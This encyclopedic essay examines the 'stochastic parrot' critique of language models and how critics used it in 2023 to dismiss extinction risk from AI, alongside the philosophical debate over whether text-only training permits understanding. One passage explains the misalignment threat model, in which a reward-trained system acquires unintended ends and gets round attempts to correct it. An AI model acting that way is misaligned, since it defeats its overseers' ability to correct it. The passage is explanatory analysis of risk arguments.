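# The Stochastic Parrot Description of Language Models as an Argument Against Prioritizing Existential Risk from AI

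## The 2021 paper and the terms of the dispute

"Stochastic parrot" is a name for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It implies that the system produces the form of language without understanding its meaning. Garson's *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that the linguist Emily M. Bender coined the term. It reached a wide readership through Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of the race to build ever larger language models. From 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, critics of the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, including some of the paper's authors, put the phrase to a new use. They argue that a stochastic parrot does not understand what it says and so cannot threaten humanity, and that talk of extinction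 is hype that distracts from the damage AI companies already do.

### Language models in late 2020

Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained on string prediction. Given some text, it estimates how likely each possible token (a character, a word or a longer string) is to come next. Some models, including Google's BERT, instead estimate a missing token from the text on both sides of the gap. A model of the next-token kind assigns a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ the probability

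P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of one token given all the tokens before it. To write text, the program typically draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

Claude Shannon proposed language models in 1949, and by the early 1980s engineers were using them in larger systems for tasks such as speech recognition. These early models used at most five words of preceding text. The Transformer, a neural network design from 2017, can process much longer stretches of text, and it kept improving as engineers made it bigger, which earlier network designs had not reliably done. BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. Google's Switch-C, the newest model in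 the paper, had about 1.6 trillion parameters.

With little or no extra training, models of this generation could summarise documents and answer questions. BERT had set records on several tests designed to measure language understanding or common sense. GPT-3 could stay on topic for paragraphs, as in a sample the paper reprints from a study of extremism by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse. In it, the model wrote a long biographical answer about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company. McGuffie and Newhouse needed no more than two attempts to produce any of their examples. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) described the models as extraordinarily good at producing convincing text under the right conditions. It also reported that most AI researchers acknowledged that the models did not actually understand language. By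 that account, the paper's claim that the models lacked understanding was close to the common view in the field.

### Cost, data and research effort

The paper is a survey and position paper with no new data or experiments, as Bender noted in her 2022 lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*, she attributed the attention it received to Google having tied it to Timnit Gebru's firing. In late November 2020, Google asked Gebru, co-lead of its Ethical AI team, to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. On 2 December, Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, maintained that the draft fell below the company's bar and that she had threatened to resign. Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, for moving files outside the company, according to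 The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*.

The paper's first complaint is about energy and money. It relies on 2019 estimates by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who found that training a Transformer with an automated search for the best network design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure was unusually wasteful, and the larger number is a poor guide to the emissions of a typical model of the time. Training BERT once emitted 1,438 pounds, according to MIT Technology Review, which is less than 1/400 as much. The argument about who is harmed is stronger. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of English language models when nobody is building comparable ones for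 Dhivehi, their language.

The paper next argues that training data taken from a very large sample of the internet is still skewed, because some people drop out at each stage. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering skews the sample further. The makers of one widely used dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, which excludes pornography but also reduces the amount of writing by and for gay and transgender people. When a dataset is too large for anyone to describe, its makers have incurred what the paper calls "documentation debt", and nobody can trace a harm back to its source in the data. Bender and colleagues propose collecting only as much text as the budget allows someone to document.

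The third complaint, about misdirected research, introduces the denial of understanding, which is the claim that language models do not understand the text they process or produce. The later dispute depends on this claim. About a quarter of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and many researchers were measuring how well such models did on tests of understanding. Bender and colleagues argue that this effort may lead nowhere, because "no actual language understanding is taking place" when the models handle these tests.

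The paper gives two reasons for its claim that language models do not understand language. The first comes from experiments in which other researchers edited test questions to remove accidental cues to the right answer, and so showed how heavily the models had relied on those cues. The second is a theoretical argument from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, best known for its thought experiment about an octopus. A language pairs form, the observable marks or sounds, with meaning, which is what people use those marks or sounds to convey about something outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a model has no access to meaning because its training data contains only form. The experiments concern BERT and its contemporaries, so they don't count against a later model that passes the corrected tests, but the argument from form applies to any system trained on text alone, however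 well it performs.

### The phrase and what it denies

Before calling a language model a parrot, Bender and colleagues describe how people interpret language. When people talk, they rely on shared background, intend to get something across, and keep track of what the other person has in mind. Readers do the same with a stranger's writing, forming a rough picture of whoever wrote it. They also do this with fluent machine text, and so read into it an intention that, according to the paper, nobody had. The paper describes a language model, despite how its output looks, as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by "probabilistic information about how they combine", and "without any reference to meaning".

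"Linguistic forms" are the bare marks. "Stitching together" suggests a collage of copied passages, but the paper's own definition of a language model doesn't require copying, because a program that scores every possible next token can produce a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data. "Haphazardly" means that no intention to communicate governs the choice of words, though the result can still be orderly. "Stochastic" means governed by chance and refers to the probabilities. The parrot, a bird that reproduces speech sounds, stands for the missing reference to meaning. Only this last part explicitly denies that language models understand. Somebody who thinks they do could accept most of the rest as a rough description of the machinery, because running on probabilities does not by itself rule out understanding.

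The paper supports this denial with three more specific ones. It says that a model's text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. The text cannot have this grounding, it argues, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine is unable to share thoughts anyway. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through this passage sentence by sentence and is sympathetic, but still finds problems with it. Much of the internet at least appears to consist of people sharing thoughts with listeners, though Salvaggio thinks the text does not carry over the intent behind it. A model is more useful if it can look up a train timetable, but he regards the timetable as simply more text. He finds the denial about the reader's mind hardest to accept, because companies now tune their models on people's judgments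 of which answers are better, and so fit the text to an imagined reader.

The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) puts more weight on the phrase's age. Next-token prediction on internet text is now one stage of training, but the phrase was coined for models that had been through little else. This change damages the 2021 paper's stated reason, which was a claim about what training had contained, more than it damages the argument from form. Defenders of that argument can reply that a rating attached to a text is still not what the text is about.

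In a footnote, the paper explains that steering a model's output towards a chosen style or topic does not amount to communicative intent, and that one should ask whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of the output. Many of the harms it then describes come from text for which nobody is accountable. Readers encounter slurs and stereotypes, or absorb them and act on them. Biased models in software that sorts applications or search results affect people who never see the text. Extremists could use a model to fill a recruitment forum with invented sympathisers. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Attackers can also extract personal information in the training data from a model, and they can extract more from larger models.

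### How much of the paper needs the denial

One way to sort these risks is to assume, for the sake of argument, that the models understand what they write, and ask whether each risk remains.

| Risk in the 2021 paper | If the models understood |
|---|---|
| Energy use and expense | Unchanged: the computation costs the same |
| Stereotypes and abuse learned from data | Largely unchanged: people understand language and still repeat the prejudices around them |
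| Misdirected research | Much weaker, though small languages and curated datasets would still lose out |
| Readers misled about who is speaking | The illusion of meaning goes; the lack of anyone accountable stays |
| Bulk text for extremists and cheats | Unchanged: the user needs only volume and fluency |
| Fluent mistranslation | Perhaps rarer; human translators err too |
| Extraction of personal data | Unchanged |

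Bender and colleagues agree about the last row, writing that this risk "doesn't hinge on seeming coherence". Rejecting the denial that language models understand would greatly weaken only the complaints about research and about misled readers. The denial serves mainly to explain why people take machine text for someone's considered words. Bender has continued to explain "stochastic parrot" in a similar way, describing it in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* as a way "to make vivid" the systems' lack of understanding. A reader could therefore reject the denial and keep most of the paper's warnings about cost, data and abuse.

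### Existential risk and the two routes to it

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not mention human extinction, either as a danger or as a fantasy to dismiss. Its conclusion lists the harms of stereotyping, denigration, the growth of extremist ideology and wrongful arrest, and traces them to the people who build and use the models, to the data, and to sheer scale. The final paragraph gives a stronger warning that software that convincingly imitates humans brings "risk of extreme harms", and says developers should treat such work as a bright line, where they need to understand the consequences in advance. It does not specify which harms would count as extreme, but the next words concern damage to "society and different social groups". Reading human extinction into that sentence would be a stretch. It would be as much of a stretch to read the paper as an assurance that nothing of the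 kind could happen, since it asks developers to imagine their project's failure before they start and to judge models by their worst performance as well as their average.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. A war or pandemic that kills millions is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuild.

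People who think AI could clear that bar usually have one of two routes in mind. The first is misuse or accident. Someone uses a capable system for mass killing, for instance by having it help design a pathogen, or an operator gives a system a critical job, such as warning of a nuclear attack, and it fails. The second is misalignment, in which a system pursues ends that its makers or users did not intend. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure, and what scores well can differ from what they wanted. A system that acquired the wrong ends in this way, and could also plan, gather resources and get round attempts to correct it, might pursue those ends at humanity's expense.

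The paper's examples include small cases of the first route. The extremists' forum is misuse and the mistranslated greeting is an accident, and neither harm required the machine to understand language. The second route has no counterpart in the paper. The closest it comes is denying that a model has any intent to communicate, which is a narrower claim than denying that a system can pursue an end. A chess program, for example, can pursue checkmate without any intent to communicate.

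## How the paper became a case against prioritizing existential risk

For two years the paper played almost no part in arguments about human extinction. The early headlines in Bender's list of its press coverage, University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots*, are mostly about Google, biased models and environmental cost. In June 2022 a Google engineer announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Gebru and Mitchell used the phrase "stochastic parrot" to explain why people might believe this. Hot Air's *We warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* (2022) reprints part of their op-ed, in which they recall warning that people attribute an intent to communicate to anything that seems humanlike, and so perceive a "mind" when they are looking at pattern matching, a habit called projection. Nine months later Gebru and Mitchell were responding to people who feared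 that the chatbot's successors could end civilisation.

### The pause letter and its footnote

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

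The letter's first sentence attributes "profound risks to society and humanity" to AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence". A footnote lists twelve supporting works in alphabetical order, which puts "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first. The list also includes two well-known arguments for fearing misalignment, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

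The signatories assumed that labs are building "powerful digital minds" and worried that nobody, including the makers, can understand or reliably control them, but they did not ask whether the machines understand anything. They asked whether people should let machines flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and whether people should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. They did not rank these dangers. Several of their proposals, such as outside audits and legal liability for harm, would help against both propaganda and a loss of control.

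In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the footnote by saying that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". By that standard the citation was bad, because the sentence attributes the risks to intelligence that rivals people's, while Bender and colleagues had attributed them to software without understanding and to the people who build it, deploy it and believe it. A more generous but strained reading, given the mention of digital minds a few lines later, takes "human-competitive intelligence" to mean only reliable success at a task, whatever goes on inside the system. That reading could justify the citation, since the 2021 paper did warn about programs that convincingly imitate people.

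Bender objected the same week, writing that the risks "have never been about 'too powerful AI'". This accurately describes the dangers she and her co-authors identified in the 2021 paper, but it doesn't show that there are no others.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work also appears in the footnote, complained to Reuters as well, on different grounds. She had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could influence people's decisions about nuclear war, climate change and other existential threats. She shared the impatience of Emily Bender and her co-authors with what she called "Hollywood-level attention", but said AI could make those threats worse well before it reached "human-level intelligence".

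### The statement of 31 March

The 2021 paper's four listed authors then replied together, including Mitchell, who had signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" but now used her own name. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published their statement through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking synthetic media, which they had suggested in 2021. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good proposals and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds".

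They offered no new argument that such minds do not exist. They cited the 2021 paper for its point that this kind of language leads readers to think "there is a sentient being behind the synthetic media". People then trust a chatbot's output uncritically and treat the program as the one that acted, although its builders are accountable for what it does.

The authors called the letter's risks hypothetical and connected them with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. They considered longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI does today. They described the Future of Life Institute as favouring a future in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They criticised exaggeration in both directions, objecting in the same sentence to the promise of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse.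 They did not estimate how likely an existential catastrophe is or explain why one could not happen.

Most of the statement concerns priorities. The authors listed three present harms, meaning damage that AI systems and their makers already do, and said the letter addressed none of them:

- companies exploit workers and take huge amounts of data to make products that enrich a few firms;
- synthetic media reproduce oppression and endanger the supply of reliable information;
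- power is concentrating in few hands, which worsens inequality.

The first charge is fair, since the letter contains nothing about unpaid artists or badly paid data workers. The other two are overstated. The signatories' first question was about propaganda, and they wrote that decisions on such questions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and colleagues quoted that line with approval, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not make these decisions either. They wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, such as artists, gig workers, migrants at digitally policed borders, and workers traumatised by filtering model output.

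They also asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding developers responsible for their products' output. They argued that the race to build larger models is a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation can change. A legislator could adopt all of these demands without taking a position on whether language models understand language.

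The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of neglect by pointing Fox Business to an FAQ page, where it says it recognises discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and other harms from AI of any capability. Mitchell's objection was to the letter's priorities. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters.

In Marketplace's interview *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (3 April 2023), Bender discussed projection and said that a chatbot neither understands nor reasons. The interviewer then asked about the idea that AI could take over the world. Bender called such talk "a large distraction and a sales technique", because saying that a company's product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. She did not argue that a program without understanding would be unable to take over, but a listener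 who had just heard her earlier answer could easily have drawn that conclusion.

### From the extinction statement to *Scientific American*

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement contains nothing about minds, understanding or intelligence, or about how extinction would happen. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said it was kept short because "people might object to small details" in a longer text (Meyer, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, 2023).

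Bender responded scornfully the same day. In a post that appears in PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*, she called the statement "a wall of shame" to which people were adding their own names. She wrote that people should be concerned about the harm that corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet". In another post, which Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she borrowed from the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, in which the monster usually turns out to be a person in a mask. She wrote that "AI bros" were screaming "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, wasted energy, the spread of bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem.

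Neither post mentions understanding, but the reference to Skynet brings in the idea of a mind, because Skynet is the military computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity. The press release for the May statement refers only to "advanced, future AI systems", and in it Hendrycks also asks governments and industry to deal with misinformation and malicious use now. A reply about digital minds was a reasonable answer to the March letter, but it doesn't address the May statement, which a person could sign while believing that AI systems have no minds at all.

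Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made the fullest version of the case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published by Scientific American on 12 August 2023. The magazine printed a revised text the following February as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". The article combines the denial of understanding with the dismissal of extinction. Hanna and Bender write that language models "have no understanding of what the text means, let alone the ability to reason". They compare the models to giant Magic 8 Balls, toys that respond to any question with a random stock phrase, which the person asking interprets as an answer. They contrast AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity" with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, which they call the real threat.

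An argument about evidence connects the article's two claims. Microsoft researchers had written 155 pages on "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI had reported that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. Hanna and Bender call both examples of "junk science", and object that nobody can test OpenAI's claim because the company will not describe the data. They add that "AI doomers" cite such work to promote a fantasy of all-powerful machines. They had a point about the citations, since the pause letter's signatories had relied on these two documents when calling AI systems "human-competitive at general tasks".

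If bad papers were the only reason to fear extinction, discrediting them would remove that reason. But it would not show that the danger is unreal, and the argument weakens if better evidence of machine ability appears. The article's policy advice depends less on what models can do. Hanna and Bender want lawmakers to rely on research into harms such as wage theft through management software, discrimination in housing and intensified policing of Black and Indigenous families. These harms would be just as serious if a model could solve new problems.

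### The argument in five steps

From these documents, and from the way journalists and readers combined them, one can assemble the following argument:

1. Language models do not understand the text they process or produce.
2. A machine would have to understand in order to cause an existential catastrophe.
3. So today's models cannot cause one and are not a stage on the way to a machine that could, and signs to the contrary are projection.
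4. Talk of extinction is therefore hype that serves AI companies and hides who is responsible for the harm their products do.
5. That talk draws attention and money away from present harms.

No single author states the whole chain. Step 1, the denial of understanding, is in the 2021 paper and in Hanna and Bender's article, and Bender restated it in 2026. The part of step 3 about projection comes from the 2021 paper, the 2022 op-ed and the statement of 31 March. The other part, that today's models are not a stage on the way to something dangerous, has weaker support. In 2021 Bender and colleagues doubted that beating tests of understanding brings anyone closer to machines that do understand, but doubting one line of research is weaker than predicting that it leads nowhere. In step 4, Bender's remark about a "sales technique" supports the claim that companies profit from the hype, and the March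 statement supports the claim that the hype hides who is responsible. The March statement and the *Scientific American* article are the main sources for step 5.

Step 2, the premise that only a machine with understanding could be dangerous on this scale, appears in none of these texts, so the reader has to supply it. The authors deny that anyone is building a digital mind, and in March they wrote of companies "claiming to build" such minds. But without step 2, the conclusion about catastrophe does not follow from that denial, because a system that isn't a mind might still threaten humanity.

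The other side is partly responsible for the missing premise. The pause letter's signatories had described the danger as minds that might outsmart people, and some journalists went further. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that some of the letter's backers expected researchers to create "dangerous, sentient AI systems" like those in *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*, though the letter itself makes no claim about sentience. Anyone who pictures the danger that way will naturally take the absence of a mind as evidence against extinction risk.

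Goudarzi's article combines these arguments for a general audience. She notes that the people who raise the gravest fears are often the ones building the technology, quotes Bender's post about the monster, and then tells readers that language models predict text without "actual understanding or knowledge". She concludes only that the models often make errors and that people should not believe them merely because they sound authoritative. In the comments, a reader who reported years of experience training neural networks went further, arguing that because the networks' results are mostly unreliable, extinction is a low risk unless people take those results for truths. That exception leaves open the possibility of a catastrophe that involves no machine understanding.

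The reconstruction therefore fits popular use better than it fits the 2021 paper. The paper lists dangers from systems that understand nothing and does not discuss extinction, so it would be unfair to treat a refutation of the reconstruction as a refutation of the paper. The later texts match the reconstruction more closely, but each author is responsible only for the steps he or she wrote down.

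### The dependence test

The steps depend to different degrees on the claim that language models don't understand. This can be measured with the same dependence test used for the 2021 paper's risks, by assuming that the models do understand and checking whether each step is still supported. Passing the test does not make a step true, and someone certain that the models understand nothing can still apply it. The test identifies which parts of the case someone could still hold after losing the argument about meaning.

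Step 5, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms, would have the same support if GPT-4 turned out to understand every word it produced. OpenAI would still have refused to describe the model's training data. Contractors would still be labelling abusive text for low pay, and police would still be arresting people on the basis of software that has nothing to do with language. Lawmakers would still have limited time. Whether talk of extinction takes up that time is a question about parliaments, newspapers and funders, and no discovery about the inside of a language model could settle it.

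The word "distraction" is easier to challenge, because it implies that existential risk doesn't deserve the attention it draws. Suppose someone dismissed warnings about extinction only because they believed that models understand nothing. If they learned that models do understand, they would have to stop calling the warnings a distraction and could argue only that attention is scarce.

### Two conclusions

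Someone who accepts most of the steps might conclude that existential risk from AI is negligible, or that it should rank below present harms, whatever its size. Another critic of the extinction statement, in PC Gamer, told readers to ask both how plausible extinction is and whether it is worth resources that could go towards privacy, bias and the effects on labour. People often conflate the two conclusions, although the evidence for one can be useless for the other.

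Meyer, a *Fortune* columnist, accepted only the conclusion about ranking. He said that a risk of extinction might exist, though he remained sceptical, and that he was "a lot more worried" that AI would fray society as he thinks social media has. Mitchell's remark about ignoring active harms also concerns only ranking. The joint statement and the *Scientific American* article are harder to classify, because words such as "imaginary" and "fantasy" suggest that the risk is close to nil, while the policies they propose require only that present harms come first.

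Steps 1 to 3 are relevant to only one of the two conclusions, that the risk is negligible, and they are not enough to establish it because they concern language models. An argument that the total risk is negligible would also have to address other kinds of AI system, as well as people who misuse a system or put it in charge of something it cannot handle.

The claim about ranking can do without the denial of understanding, but it has to deal with the size of the stakes. Suppose the chance that AI causes human extinction this century were one in a thousand. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be

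8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000,

and longtermists would add the loss of everyone who might have lived later. On that reckoning a small risk outranks many certain harms. Someone who puts present harms first can answer that nobody knows the real probability, or that work on present harms does more good for each pound spent. They can also say that what a company owes to people it is wronging now is a matter of justice, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. None of these answers depends on what a language model understands.

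## Whether training on text alone rules out understanding

Step 1, the denial of understanding, depends mainly on the argument from form, which Bender and Alexander Koller, a linguist at Saarland University, published in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) in 2020. They argue that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn ..." ("a priori" means knowable by reasoning, before testing any particular system).

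### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller call a speaker's purpose, such as conveying information or asking for something, the communicative intent. It is always about something outside language, even if that is only an imaginary world in the speaker's mind. They define meaning as a relation, which is a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. To understand an expression is to get from e to i.

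A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across uses. Listeners start from the conventional meaning and use what they know about the situation to work out the intent. If a friend says that a photographer asked her to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to guess that she put a hand inside her coat. Bender and Koller claim that a system that sees only expressions can learn neither M nor C.

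Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, living on separate desert islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

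The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B did to similarly worded messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus fails because a useful answer requires connecting words to real things and reasoning about them.

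Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, and none of its five answers would have helped. One advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store.

Bender and Koller also describe two narrower cases. In one, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program run, and then has to work out what a program would output. In the other, it learns from English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair, and their point is that the training data leave out exactly what the task requires.

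Their evidence from child development is less convincing. They cite research showing that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and that infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from a broadcast. Television shows pictures along with speech, so the children who learned nothing from it had more than form to learn from. The studies suggest that children need interaction, but they provide little evidence about a learner that can read more sentences than any child will ever hear.

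### From "never given" to "cannot learn"

The argument can be set out in four lines:

- Meaning relates expressions to intents, which concern things outside language.
- A language model's training data contain only expressions.
- Nobody can learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.
- So a language model cannot learn meaning, and therefore does not understand.

The third line of argument is the easiest to resist. Bender summarized it to TIME in 2023, saying that a machine-learning system cannot be expected to learn what is missing from its training data: "Otherwise you're expecting magic." But learners often work out things that nobody put in the data. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity caused the movement. Their other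 example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, yet the shapes it predicts often leave room for one in the right place. If people's meanings shaped the text they wrote, a learner might be able to infer something about those meanings from the text.

Both pairs of authors describe text as a projection of something richer. Bender and Koller conclude that reconstructing the islanders' intents from it is hopeless. Piantadosi and Hill cite a result showing that one can sometimes recover the geometry of a high-dimensional physical system from the record of a single measured quantity. This doesn't prove that text is enough for understanding, but it does mean that anyone who argues otherwise has to show what this particular projection loses, not just that text is a projection.

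If training on text alone leaves something out, it is most plausibly the connection between words and particular objects. Bender and Koller argue that an octopus that had worked out every relation between the words "coconut", "rope" and "tree" would still be unable to pick out the coconut from a row of objects on the beach. I think none of the replies overcomes this for a system that has only ever had text. The disagreement is about whether picking out the object is essential to understanding or only one part of it.

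Bender and Koller also address the suggestion that enough text would produce understanding. They reply that however long the octopus listens, people keep forming new intents, so it would have to memorise infinitely many exchanges. This argument assumes that the only alternative to grasping meaning is memorising. A child who has learned how to carry digits can add two numbers that nobody has ever added, without having memorised the sum. A model might learn similar rules, and one would have to examine the model to find out.

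### Words without objects, and borrowed reference

Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, also challenge the first line. They accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that reference, the connection between a word and an object, is the key to meaning. "Justice" doesn't refer to an object, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot. Even for "postage stamp", the typical object matters less than one might think. People would still recognise stamps made of glass, or stamps that exist only online, because a stamp is something you pay for to get a letter delivered.

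On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a word's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, as "force" gets much of its meaning from the equation f = m · a. Piantadosi and Hill therefore think that finding out what a model means by a word requires examining how its internal states relate to each other. They cite one study in which a text-only model recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which, and another in which a model needed only a few examples to match its own colour space to the real one. They still count reference as part of some meanings and accept that the octopus lacks it.

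The accusation is only partly fair. Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent, which can be about abstract or imaginary things, so "perpetual motion machine" is not a counterexample to their definition. But allowing such intents also weakens their argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. If an intent can be about a world that exists only in someone's head, then what lies outside language is another mental representation, and it is less obvious that a system could never learn to build a similar one from text.

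Another reply concerns the second line, that the training data contain only form. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants might trace it in the sand by accident, or Luke, a logic student who has read one mistaken line about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, might send it in a text message. The ants' pattern has no meaning, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

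Luke has no experience of Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. When Luke uses the name "Peano", it still refers to Peano, because he learned it from a community whose use of the name traces back to the man. In the same way, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". Philosophers call this view externalism. Mandelkern and Linzen infer that a language model receives words with histories rather than bare marks, and that these histories may be enough to make the model's own words refer, whether or not it has any access to them.

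They don't claim to have proved this. The model would have to count as a member of the speech community, and perhaps have at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave both questions open. They also note that Bender and Koller asked a different question, whether a model can *learn* what words mean. The name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia refers to Peano, but nobody concludes that the encyclopedia understands mathematics. Externalism may likewise show that a chatbot's sentences are meaningful without showing that the chatbot understands them.

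Mandelkern and Linzen's last example is harder for Bender and Koller to dismiss. Izzy grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He learns to hold ordinary conversations and asks people to let him out. Most of us would surely say that he understands what he is asking for, although he has never seen anything but text. One could object that Izzy has a human brain and can try out messages on other people, while Bender and Koller's octopus mostly just listens. But then the octopus fails because it lacks a suitable brain or practice in conversation, and learning only from text no longer explains the failure.

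### What can be proved about learning from text

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tried to settle the third line mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They start from Bender and Koller's concession in the 2020 paper that code on GitHub contains some information about what programs do, because it includes unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code gives the expected result. Bender and Koller had added that a learner could use the tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Merrill and colleagues give the learner more help by letting it check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, always with the correct result.

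If every expression has the same value in every context, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can tell which expressions are equivalent. For each expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same value. It then uses that string's position in the list to represent the value, so "2+6" and "8" get the same number.

This no longer holds when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages, each with a hidden number M, in which a program checks whether some visible number n is less than M. M can also be infinite, which makes the check always true. A learner that has tried every n up to a million cannot tell whether M is infinite or 1,000,001. However many questions the learner asks, it will get some language in the family wrong.

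They call this a fundamental limit on learning from text, but it is a narrow one. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. Their standard allows no mistakes. If n had an upper limit, the learner could find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A person restricted to the same questions would fail too, so the theorem limits what anyone, human or machine, can learn from a certain kind of evidence.

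A later proof favours the other side. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, consider entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. They begin with very simple speakers, who pick at random among the sentences they believe. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

P(x, then y) = P(x, then x).

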